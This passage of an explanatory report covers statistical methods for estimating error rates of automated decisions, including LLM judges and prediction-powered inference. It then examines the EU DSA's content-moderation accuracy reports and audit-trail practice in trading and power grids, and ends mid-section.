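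They also tried a simpler design for 2022, sampling 100 reports that the classifier had labelled as hate crimes and 100 from all the rest. The first sample contained 60 hate crimes and the second none. The estimated total was 4,618, with a misleadingly small margin of error because the standard formula assigns no uncertainty to a group whose sample contains no hate crimes. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 100 reports could not rule out a rate of 3%, which would mean more than 40,000 hate crimes among the reports the classifier had not labelled.

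*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples posts every day to measure the share of views that went to violating content. A post's chance of selection therefore depends on both its views and its risk score. Using the score yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. Pinterest gives posts without a score a typical one, because weighting cannot correct for a post that had no chance of selection.

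A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly outdated score, the interval became 63% wider, while the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. Relying too heavily on the score widens the interval more. In another simulation, they raised the score to the fourth power. A fifth of the sampled posts were then violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with tiny chances of selection carried very large weights.

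### When reviewers are wrong

So far the experts have always been right. In practice two reviewers often disagree, and simple agreement rates make them look more consistent than they are. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 cases. Both reviewers pass 85 and both fail 5, while each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of cases, but since each passes 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

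kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 15 cases that at least one reviewer failed, the reviewers agreed on only five.

Blind double review exposes such disagreements. Two people judge each case without seeing each other's verdicts or, ideally, the system's decision, and a senior reviewer settles the cases where they differ. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, with a record of how often they agree. At Pinterest, using the majority verdict of three reviewers instead of one reviewer's verdict raised precision and recall by about three points each, measured against expert labels. But reviewers will still agree on the wrong answer if the guidelines mislead them all in the same way.

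When an owner knows how often reviewers err, it can correct the total. Suppose 10,000 decisions include 200 errors. Reviewers recognise 90% of the real errors (r) and wrongly fault 1% of the correct decisions (f). They report 180 real errors and 98 false ones, a measured rate of 2.78%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on disease screening, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f) = (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.02

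The owner can estimate r and f by giving reviewers cases for which a panel of experts has already settled the answer.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the reviewers' true f is 1.5% but the owner believes it is 1%, the corrected rate is 2% instead of 1.4%. Measuring an f of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 decisions known to be correct. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore focus on limiting false positives, and apply the correction only when false positives become a noticeable share of the total.

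### Combining AI judgements with human labels

A language model can check far more decisions than people can, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure those mistakes and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

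Here f is the AI's verdict and Y is the human's, each equal to 1 if the decision is judged wrong and 0 if it is judged right. The first term is the error rate according to the AI in a large sample of N decisions. The second is the average amount by which the AI overcounts errors in a smaller sample of n decisions that people have also checked. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

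Suppose an AI checks 100,000 decisions and judges 3% of them wrong. People check another 1,000, also drawn at random, and find 20 errors. The AI flags 19 of those 20, plus 11 decisions that were correct, so it overcounts by 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point. The estimate is 3% − 1% = 2%. The variance now has two parts:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

This comes to 0.68 points, compared with 0.87 from the human labels alone. Without the AI, people would have had to check about 1,600 decisions to get the same precision.

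A poor AI judge can make the estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying the AI's verdicts by a weight chosen from the data. When the AI is uninformative, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which reduces the margin to 0.56 points, the same as if people had checked about 2,400 decisions without the AI.

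The Rogan–Gladen correction can also be applied to an AI judge, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance in large samples.

High agreement between an AI and people isn't enough to make the AI's raw verdicts safe to use. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models and trained raters had a weighted kappa of 0.66, which is considered "substantial agreement". Chance would produce differences between topics as large as those in the models' scores only about twice in 10,000 times (p = 0.00019). But the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47).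 The models had mainly graded one topic too generously. After their scores were corrected with the human labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

The correction also made the human labels go further. If ρ is the correlation between AI and human scores, then n human labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With about 215 essays per topic and a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.42 between automated and human grades, 30 human labels gave an estimate as precise as 47 would have given on their own. Arawjo suggests using at least 30 labels per group and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Thirty labels may be enough for essay grades, but if a system errs 2% of the time, a random sample of 30 decisions will usually contain one error or none.

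### When the human sample is not random

The correction assumes that the AI errs in the same way on the decisions people checked as on the rest. Suppose that, in the example, people check only decisions that users have appealed. If the AI judges those as well as people do, the measured overcount is zero and the estimate stays at 3%, although the true rate is 2%. Checking more appeals would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

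Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested the effect of non-random labelling on housing data with known prices. They made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, then estimated how prices related to income and other local features. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the labelled homes. The bias generally grew as expensive homes became more likely to be labelled.

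Unequal chances of selection don't bias the estimate if the owner knows them and weights for them, as in sampling by score. Selection that depends on the outcome in an unknown way can bias it. Comparing checked and unchecked cases by language or length may reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because nobody knows the right answers for the unchecked cases.

Song and colleagues also tested using the same labelled homes both to train the model and to correct it. The model looks more accurate on those homes than it is elsewhere, so the correction is too small. In the worst setting, intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time for most of the quantities estimated. The same problem arises when an owner adjusts an AI judge's instructions after seeing where it disagrees with reviewers, then uses those same cases to correct its error rate. The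 owner should draw fresh cases for the correction.

A random sample can also come from the wrong population. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a classifier of clothing photographs that would also have to handle photographs rotated by 20 degrees. No number of labels on upright photographs was enough to measure its errors on rotated ones. Similarly, a large audit of last year's posts can't establish the error rate on a new kind of video.

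### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample whose size the owner fixed beforehand. Owners who collect checks every day are tempted to compute the interval every day and act as soon as it excludes the rate they consider acceptable, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If the true rate equals the acceptable rate and they look after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes it is about 19%, rather than the 5% for a single look.

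A confidence sequence avoids this problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines a 95% sequence as a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value, however many times people look at the results. To achieve this, the intervals have to be wider. A simple method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the 5% risk of a miss among all possible sample sizes. With a sample of 1,000, its margin is 9.5 percentage points, too wide to be useful for an error rate of 2%. The margin is this wide because the method allows for the most variable data possible.

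For rare errors, a running ratio works much better. Suppose 2% is acceptable and the owners want to detect 4%. They start the ratio at 1, double it after each error (0.04 / 0.02) and multiply it by about 0.98 after each correct decision (0.96 / 0.98). If the true rate is 2%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the owners can look at it after every check and stop whenever they like. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) attributes this guarantee to Ville's inequality. If the true rate is 4%, the ratio reaches 20 after about 400 checks on average.

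This test is good for deciding whether a new system is acceptable but poor at catching a fault that starts late, because the ratio keeps shrinking while the system works well. If the error rate doubled after 10,000 checks at 2%, the owners would need about 8,400 more checks on average before the ratio reached 20. The cumulative sum chart doesn't have this weakness, but it raises occasional false alarms. Some newer methods have a similar trade-off. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes monthly monitoring of credit-risk models in which, at the 5% setting, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

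### What sampling cannot repair

If experts check a random sample of 1,000 from a day's 10 million decisions and find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, or about 200,000 wrong decisions that day. The experts can reverse the 20 they found. The rest stand unless somebody finds them another way, and the people they affect have had no human review, which some data protection laws require.

A sample can help engineers fix errors beyond the sample if the errors have a common cause. If 12 of the 20 errors came from one faulty update, engineers could search for every decision the update affected and run them again. They could also move the threshold or retrain the classifier, which would help future users. When errors have no common cause, engineers can't find other affected decisions with this kind of search.

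Random sampling offers little protection against a single disastrous decision. If one of a platform's 10 million daily posts contains a credible plan for an attack, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of including it. The platform is more likely to catch that post if it ranks cases by expected harm and responds quickly to user reports.

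## Measuring and reporting the accuracy of content moderation

A random sample gives an error rate only if somebody has settled which decisions count as errors. This is harder on a social media platform than on a power grid, where engineers can usually establish whether a line had a fault. The platform's standard is a written policy that people have to interpret, and most of those people work for the platform.

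### How a platform checks its decisions

A policy might ban the sale of prescription drugs and include definitions and examples. Reviewers apply it to posts and label each violation with the rule it breaks. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company also trains its classifiers on these labels, so the classifiers can repeat mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

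Before Meta fully launches a classifier, it runs the software on current posts and only logs what the software would have done, and reviewers check those decisions. X likewise has people confirm that a new automated rule is precise enough before launch. After launch, Meta tracks the number of removals and appeals and the share of appeals that succeed, and engineers may investigate anything abnormal. Meta also keeps lists of known violating images, texts and links, and typically removes anything that matches. If an entry produces odd figures, staff review it again, since one wrong entry can take down every copy of a harmless picture.

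Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers. A platform can score both by the share of audited decisions that match an expert's verdict. If an expert checks 50 of a reviewer's decisions and agrees with 46, the score is 92%. With so few checks, the reviewer's true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%, so a ranking based on one week's scores is weak evidence of which reviewers are more accurate.

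Experts also disagree about how to label posts. For its published accuracy figures, Meta may have two people label a sampled post and a third decide if they disagree, according to its *Precision* (2025). Suppose each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The first two are both wrong in 1% of cases and disagree in 18%. The third gets a tenth of those disagreements wrong, so the final error rate is 1% + 1.8%, or 2.8%.

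### Why the right answer is disputed

Labellers don't err independently when the rule itself is unclear, for example about whether a nude photograph is pornography, art or medical advice.

Appeals give a rough measure of how often a second decision matches the first. In the first half of 2025, users filed about 2.25 million complaints about ordinary posts that Facebook had removed, and Meta restored about 786,000 posts. The second decision therefore agreed with the first about 65% of the time. Agreement was 88% for hateful conduct, 83% for bullying and harassment, and 45% for adult nudity. Users chose which removals to contest, so agreement across all removals is almost certainly much higher.

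Labels also change when a platform retrains its reviewers. On Instagram, the measured share of views that went to adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affect how people label the samples, so users may have seen no more nudity than before.

The platform also writes the policy that determines what counts as an error. A platform that banned all swearing could remove every post containing a swear word and make almost no mistakes by its own standard, even if most users and every court thought the posts were harmless.

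### Four common measures

Platforms mostly publish four kinds of figure.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Violations that stay up |
| Prevalence | Views of violating posts ÷ all views | Wrongful removals |
| Reversal rate | Removals reversed ÷ all removals | Errors that nobody contests |
| Proactive rate | Violations removed before a user report ÷ all violations removed | Violations that nobody finds |

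Precision is the most useful of these measures for someone whose post was removed. Meta's precision figure implies that one in ten removals was a mistake. Meta also publishes wrongful removals as a share of everything users post, which was less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower because it divides the same mistakes by all posts instead of by removals.

Prevalence measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a violating post with a million views counts far more than one with ten, and a threat that only its target reads barely affects the figure. Prevalence can fall for reasons unrelated to moderation. If a platform doubles its total views by recommending harmless videos, prevalence halves even though users see just as many violating posts.

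The proactive rate, the share of removals made before anyone reported the content, is the easiest measure to misread. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The rate would still have been 92% if Meta had missed another 159 million. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute points to leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers, though Meta said the documents gave a selective view. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of what a system did cannot establish whether it was right. To establish that, people have to judge a sample of its decisions.

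### Few reversals, many errors

A platform can have a low reversal rate because it makes few mistakes or because few users appeal. In this made-up example, reviewers at both platforms restore 90% of the wrongly removed posts that users appeal.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful removals appealed | 1,500 (5%) | 3,000 (60%) |
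| Posts restored | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| Reversal rate | 1.35% | 2.7% |
| Error rate | 30% | 5% |

Platform A makes six times as many mistakes but reverses half as many, so ranking the platforms by reversals would put them in the wrong order.

Facebook's European figures show the same difficulty. In two categories, Meta restored about 2.5% of the posts it had removed.

| | Hateful conduct | Cybersecurity |
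|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 923,388 | 1,577,212 |
| Complaints | 197,216 | 41,393 |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 22,804 | 38,730 |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 12% | 94% |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 2.5% | 2.5% |

(Some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods, so the shares are approximate.)

Hardly anyone contested Meta's cybersecurity removals, but nearly everyone who did succeeded. About 94% of the removals were mistakes if Meta was wrong as often about the ones nobody contested, but only 2.5% were if it was right about all of those. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since users are more likely to appeal when they know they did nothing wrong, but the reversal rate isn't enough to estimate it more precisely.

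The number of appeals can be just as uninformative. Davy writes that Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in late 2024, while the number of appeals stayed level and successful appeals more than doubled. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook advised the company to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

### What EU law requires

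Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their automated moderation. They must describe the software, its purposes and its safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

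The DSA doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't specify which decisions to test or how to determine the right answers. They argued for interpreting accuracy as precision and recall, because the share of decisions that are correct is misleading when violations are rare.

Platforms initially chose their own indicators. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Meta reported the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, the share varied by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Since these figures are all above 4.1%, the combined figure must include other actions that Meta reversed less often. These may be mainly account closures, since Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in that period. Meta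 warned that some errors are never reversed and that some of the actions it reverses were not errors.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common reporting templates from July 2025. Large platforms must now report on the same half-year periods, in machine-readable files, within two months of each period's end. They must keep the reports public for five years and mark any corrected version. The templates require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and for each of the 24 official languages.

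### The first harmonised reports

In February 2026, platforms published the first reports under the new templates, covering July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures from eight large platforms. The table below shows the figures for seven of them, with a last column calculated from the other three.

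| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

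The last column gives a clue to which posts each platform tested. If accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (r) all describe the same set of posts, the share of those posts that break the rules is

b = (1 − A) / (1 − 2r + r/P)

The denominator is the number of errors per violating post, which is (1 − r) misses plus (r/P − r) wrongful flags. For TikTok, the formula gives 0.082 / 0.085, or about 96%.

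Facebook's figures therefore fit a test on ordinary posts, very few of which break the rules, and TikTok's fit one on posts that nearly all break them. This difference makes it meaningless to compare the two accuracy figures. It also explains how Facebook can miss almost half of all violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%, while TikTok has much higher recall but lower accuracy.

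Recall probably means different things too. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, which is the same percentage as TikTok's recall. If TikTok calculated recall this way, violations that neither people nor automated systems found don't lower the figure.

YouTube reported recall so low that a classifier that never removed anything would be about as accurate. Yet according to Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, YouTube also reported that automated means alone detected 99% of the posts and ads it acted on. Software that misses nearly every violation could hardly have found so large a share of them, so YouTube may have measured recall in some unusual way.

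Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, at most about 12% of decisions could be wrong, but the accuracy figure implies that 16% were. The mismatch could arise if Snapchat averaged each measure separately across countries or kinds of content.

Precision is somewhat easier to compare because its denominator is usually the posts a system acted on, but the published figures still cover different things. Meta reported 96% for Facebook's automated moderation in the EU and "more than 90%" for its enforcement worldwide, which includes reviewers' decisions. TikTok reported 97.6%, down from 99.2% six months earlier, but it had also added comments to the content it counts. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025. If automation removed 93.8% of them and 2.4% of those removals were wrong,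 it made about 2.5 million mistakes.

The language figures are even less comparable. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. National figures are a poor substitute because a classifier that works well in a country's main language may work badly in a minority language.

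Common templates also can't make platforms' rules the same. Maynard's *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* points out that the law lists categories such as hate speech but leaves each platform to decide which posts belong in them. The accuracy figures are therefore more useful for tracking one platform over time, if its rules and method stay the same, than for comparing platforms.

### Checking the reports against the database

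Readers can partly check platforms' transparency reports against the statements the platforms file in the DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a benefit of the new reporting templates, which use the same categories as the database.

Trujillo and colleagues compared all 630 million statements that the eight platforms had filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports. The figures below cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

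| | Actions in the platform's report | Statements in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |

Some difference is reasonable because, as Maynard notes, the reports count actions while the database counts statements, and one statement can cover several actions. That might explain TikTok's gap, but it is unlikely to explain YouTube's, where the report has more than 100 times as many actions as the database has statements. Snapchat's figure changed after Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original in April. Maynard's data from May show 11.3 million actions, still far more than the database has.

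User notices show equally large gaps. Snapchat's database entries attribute about 1.76 million actions to notices of illegal content, while its report attributes 2,961.

The database's records of automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their 237 million statements as fully automated, although Meta reports extensive automated moderation. If Meta still labels its statements this way, the share of decisions that platforms classed as fully automated in 2026, 43%, is probably too low. Pinterest reported that automated means alone detected 99% of the violations it acted on, but it marked automated detection in only about 1% of its database entries.

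X had the worst entries. It filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days, although the law requires platforms to file without undue delay. In nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements, X reported that the decision concerned synthetic media and was made without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues considered this implausible. They gave X the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, for its database entries, but 4.67 for its report. The scores involve some judgement, but the gap suggests that separate teams prepare the entries and the report.

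The problems existed before the templates. *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) also found that platforms filed statements inconsistently, and noted that the database lacks language-specific data. Researchers therefore cannot use it to check a platform's accuracy in Maltese or Slovenian.

### Independent audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG (2026) counted 23 platforms and two search engines subject to this duty in 2025. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Google explains in its response to its audit. The last two come with recommendations. Companies must publish the audit report and an account of their response within three months of receiving the report, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency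 online*.

The audits cover the reporting duties in Articles 15 and 42, so Maynard goes too far in treating the figures in the transparency reports as unaudited. But an auditor's opinion concerns whether the company met a legal obligation. A platform could get a positive opinion for publishing an accuracy figure and calculating it as described, even if the figure was a poor measure of how often the platform wrongly removes posts. To verify the error rate itself, the auditor would need to draw a fresh random sample of decisions and have independent people judge them.

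Outsiders can also test whether a company's documents agree with each other. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) describes such a test for Instagram, using its transparency reports, database entries, risk assessment and audit reports. If figures contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove the figures right, since they all start with the company's own data.

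Thirty lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators examined the DSA documents at a workshop in October 2025. They concluded that large platforms prioritise the formalities of reporting (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The first harmonised reports came out after the workshop and improved the format more than the substance.

### Language models as moderators

Platforms are giving more content moderation work to large language models, which can read a policy and apply it to a post together with its caption and context. Meta expects to move to these models over the next few years, with people reviewing fewer routine cases and focusing more on sensitive and difficult ones.

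Most of the results published so far come from the companies. In a 2025 test, the newest models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than either Meta's existing software or its reviewers. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, AI systems found more than twice as many posts with adult sexual solicitation as people did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They also cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%.

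These are large improvements, and changing the threshold alone cannot both catch more violations and make fewer mistakes. But relative figures don't show the actual error rate. A 60% reduction could take it from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. The results for solicitation also may not carry over to hateful conduct, where a model has to recognise irony, quotation and reclaimed slurs.

Performance may also vary by language. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 23.1% of the actions its earlier automation took on Facebook posts in Italian and 10.7% of those in English. Italian users may simply have appealed more often, so the gap doesn't prove the software was worse in Italian. A platform could test this by having fluent speakers check random samples of a model's decisions in each language.

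Meta also credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But some of the fall may come from a change in measurement, because Meta had announced in March that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports.

Using similar models to moderate and to measure could hide errors. If neither model recognises drug dealers' latest code word, measured prevalence stays low while the number of drug advertisements rises. To find out how much both models have missed, the platform needs people to label a random sample without seeing either model's output.

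## Records that allow fast decisions to be reconstructed

An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records from which people can reconstruct a decision after the event. When a system decides too fast or too often for people to review each decision, its owners need an audit trail to explain a disputed one. Nobody at Knight Capital watched its router make 4 million unwanted trades, but investigators could later trace the fault to an old program on one server because records of the code, the orders and the trades had survived.

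### What to store

Suppose the example platform removes a post and the author sues eight months later. To explain the removal, the platform needs everything in this table.

| Record | Example | Why staff can't look it up later |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the classifier received it | Caption, shrunken image, "3 user reports" | The author edits the caption, and more reports arrive |
| Model version | Classifier 41 | Engineers have retrained the classifier |
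| Rule version | Drug sales policy of 3 March | Lawyers have rewritten the policy |
| Score | 0.62 | The new classifier gives a different score |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Staff have moved it |
| Action | Removed, author notified | An appeal may have changed the post's status |
| Time | 14:03:07.212 UTC | Nothing else shows whether a faulty update came first |
| Human intervention | None before removal; reviewer 118 rejected the appeal | Reviewers have left or forgotten |

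The input is easy to record incorrectly because staff tend to write down the facts instead of what the system received. In Citigroup's trading error, for example, the share index's real price would not have explained the figure on the trader's screen, because the bank's system had used a price of −1.

The software version in each decision record should come from the machine that made the decision. At Knight Capital, a company-wide release record would have shown the wrong version for the one server that technicians had failed to update.

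A trading firm also has to record which strategy produced each order. ESMA warns that when several algorithms trade at once, supervisors may be unable to tell which of them caused disorderly or abusive trading. AI agents make this harder because one agent can hand work to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record called decision–action lineage. It links the source data to the model's inference and recommendation, then to the action and its effect, with a separate entry for every handoff between agents.

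Storage costs depend mostly on which inputs are kept. At 2 kilobytes per decision, records of the platform's 10 million daily decisions take up about 7 terabytes a year. Keeping a 500-kilobyte image for each post as well would raise that to about 1,800 terabytes. The platform could keep images only for removed posts and a random sample of the rest, but then it couldn't fully explain most decisions to leave a post up.

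### When clock error reverses cause and effect

Investigators usually have to merge logs from several machines, each with its own clock. For example, a program's sale might push down a share price 20 milliseconds later. If the exchange's clock is right but the program's clock is 30 milliseconds fast, the merged log will show the sale 10 milliseconds after the price drop it caused.

| Event | True time | Recorded time |
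|---|---|---|
| Program sells | 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.030 |
| Price falls | 10:00:00.020 | 10:00:00.020 |

From the merged log, an investigator would conclude that the program had reacted to a fall that it had in fact caused.

If each clock can be wrong by up to e in either direction, two recorded times must differ by more than 2e for investigators to be certain which event came first. The permitted error therefore determines which questions about the order of events they can answer.

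| Clocks | Permitted error | Gap needed to be sure of the order |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading firms in the EU | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| Recorders on the North American grid | 2 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Most US brokers' clocks, under a 2026 proposal | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Voice trading in the EU | 1 second | 2 seconds |

The EU figures originally came from a regulation known as RTS 25. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) replaced it, though Britain keeps its own version of RTS 25. The new regulation keeps the 100-microsecond limit for high-frequency traders but requires them to record times in steps of 0.1 microseconds. The old rule required steps of 1 microsecond, according to A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication.

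The extra digits help to order two events stamped by the same clock, because the clock's error is nearly the same for both. They don't make the clock more accurate, and the recorded time can still be wrong by a thousand of those steps. Races between high-frequency firms typically last 5 to 10 microseconds, so the firms' own logs can't establish who sent an order first, though the exchange's log can establish whose order arrived first.

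A timestamp from a perfect clock can still be misleading if software applies it after the message has waited in a queue. The EU therefore requires exchanges and their members to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply timestamps, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement at least once a year.

RTS 6 requires high-frequency trading firms to record every order immediately after sending it, including the person or algorithm responsible for the decision, and to keep the record for five years.

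### The Flash Crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their main account of the Flash Crash of May 2010. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, blames the delay on a lack of both data and tools.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records that existed before the consolidated audit trail. No single record followed an order from the customer through brokers to the exchange. The brokers' main audit trail did not yet cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Another system, electronic blue sheets, gave regulators details of completed trades on request, but it didn't show cancelled orders. To combine these sources, staff had to convert them to one format and match records that often had no common identifier, which the SEC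 says was slow and prone to error.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. It links records in what the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". For example, a broker might number an order A17 and pass it to a second broker, which numbers it B52 and sends it to an exchange as X90. Each report includes the order's numbers before and after the handoff, so the CAT can connect A17 to X90 and give the whole chain one identifier. Regulators get the final links at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade, so they can use the CAT to investigate a crash but not to stop one.

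The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day, but the 154 trillion events of 2024 averaged about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times as many. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was about $248 million. Cloud fees fell from about $1.25 per million events in 2022 to $0.88 in 2024, but the growth in volume cancelled out the saving.

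The SEC has since cut costs by reducing what the CAT does.

- Since December 2024, the CAT no longer has to link market makers' quotes for options into order histories.
- In January 2026 the SEC removed customers' names, addresses and birth dates, so regulators who want to know who placed an order must get the name from another system.
- In March 2026 it ended the routine delivery of provisional links the day after a trade. It also allowed the deletion of data more than three years old, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Approves Cost-Saving Measures for the Consolidated Audit Trail*.

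XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) puts the savings from the March changes at $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The approved 2026 budget is about $156 million.

Funding for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) is still unsettled. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on who should pay. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says the proposal would also require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and to keep the results for three years. An investigator could use those results to correct for a clock that was 30 milliseconds fast. Comments on the proposal are due by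 25 January 2027.

The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, and the Flash Crash began in futures on the S&P 500. Investigators of a similar crash today could follow the share orders much faster, but they would still have to combine them with separate futures records.

### Disturbance recorders in power grids

Investigators of the 2003 North American blackout had plenty of recordings, but many of the recorders' clocks disagreed, so they had to work out the sequence of events from thousands of separate items. The Task Force recommended synchronised recorders, and the North American standard PRC-002 now requires three kinds of these recorders at selected important sites.

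| Recorder | What it captures | Minimum detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | When each breaker opened or closed | Time of each change |
| Fault | Voltage and current waves during a short circuit | 16 samples per cycle, for half a second |
| Dynamic disturbance | Slower swings in voltage, power and frequency | 30 values a second, continuously |

A fault recording can show whether a relay measured a real short circuit, but it ends too soon to capture a swing that builds over minutes. Clocks are allowed to be off by 2 milliseconds, which is accurate enough to put most relay operations in order, since a relay takes at least 10 milliseconds to act. But two breakers that open 3 milliseconds apart could still appear in the wrong order.

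Owners have to keep this data retrievable for only ten days, so investigators must request it quickly after a disturbance. Ten days is enough after a blackout that everyone notices, but it is less useful when a small, unexplained trip turns out months later to have been an early sign of a wrong setting.

A separate standard, PRC-028, extends recording to wind, solar and battery plants, with a transition period to 2030. Missing fault recordings left many of the disconnections in the Iberian blackout unexplained.

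### Replay

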